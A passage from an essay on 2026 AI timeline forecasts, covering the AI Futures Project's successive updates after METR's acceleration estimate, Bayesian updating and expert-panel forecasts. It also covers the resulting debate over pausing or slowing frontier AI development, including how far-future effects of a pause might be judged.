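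Their forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates. The large change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration.

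Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate. Even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the probability of an acceleration that large by November had been below 4 percent. If a rival model had put that probability at 40 percent, the result would have raised its odds relative to Kokotajlo's more than tenfold. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now think that an AI system able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

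This is how shared evidence is supposed to work, although the people who came to agree were colleagues who already shared a model. Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI, thinks an arrival in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). Mowshowitz also thinks many people were correcting for earlier failures to update, since the labs had been describing the acceleration for months. This complaint has some merit, because a consistent Bayesian cannot predict the direction of their own next update. Repeated changes in the same direction can therefore be a sign of reacting too slowly, though three changes are too few to prove it.

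Opinions outside this circle were much further apart in the spring. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert on the institute's panel expected most panelists to agree by 2050 that it exists, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2047. That question sets a different standard, including a limit on cost, and the panel answered it six months before METR's estimate. The panel also expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person three to four hours. Anthropic's Mythos model passed three hours while the survey was still open. The next surveys will show whether such results have brought the panel's dates closer to the AI Futures Project's.

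People who agree about the dates still disagree about a pause. Lifland and colleagues conclude from the earlier dates that it is extremely urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, and also calls for a pause. Amodei, whose company's progress METR had measured, wants to slow down too but still rejects a pause. The news seems to have increased support for slowing down among people who already thought AI dangerous, but it has not settled how far to go, because earlier dates make both sides' concerns more pressing. Safety researchers have less time to finish their work, and losing a lead to an authoritarian government matters more if the lead is about to become decisive.

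These opinions also don't settle whether the far-future effects would be good or bad. Someone can support a pause to avoid a takeover next year without having any opinion about the next million years. A panel could separate these questions by asking its members whether a pause would make a takeover by 2040 less likely, and then whether preventing a takeover would make the far future better. Even the first answer would be hard to check, because forecasters will see what happens with a pause or without one, but not both. The forecast for the other case will remain untested unless later pauses, or pauses in other countries, are similar enough to compare.
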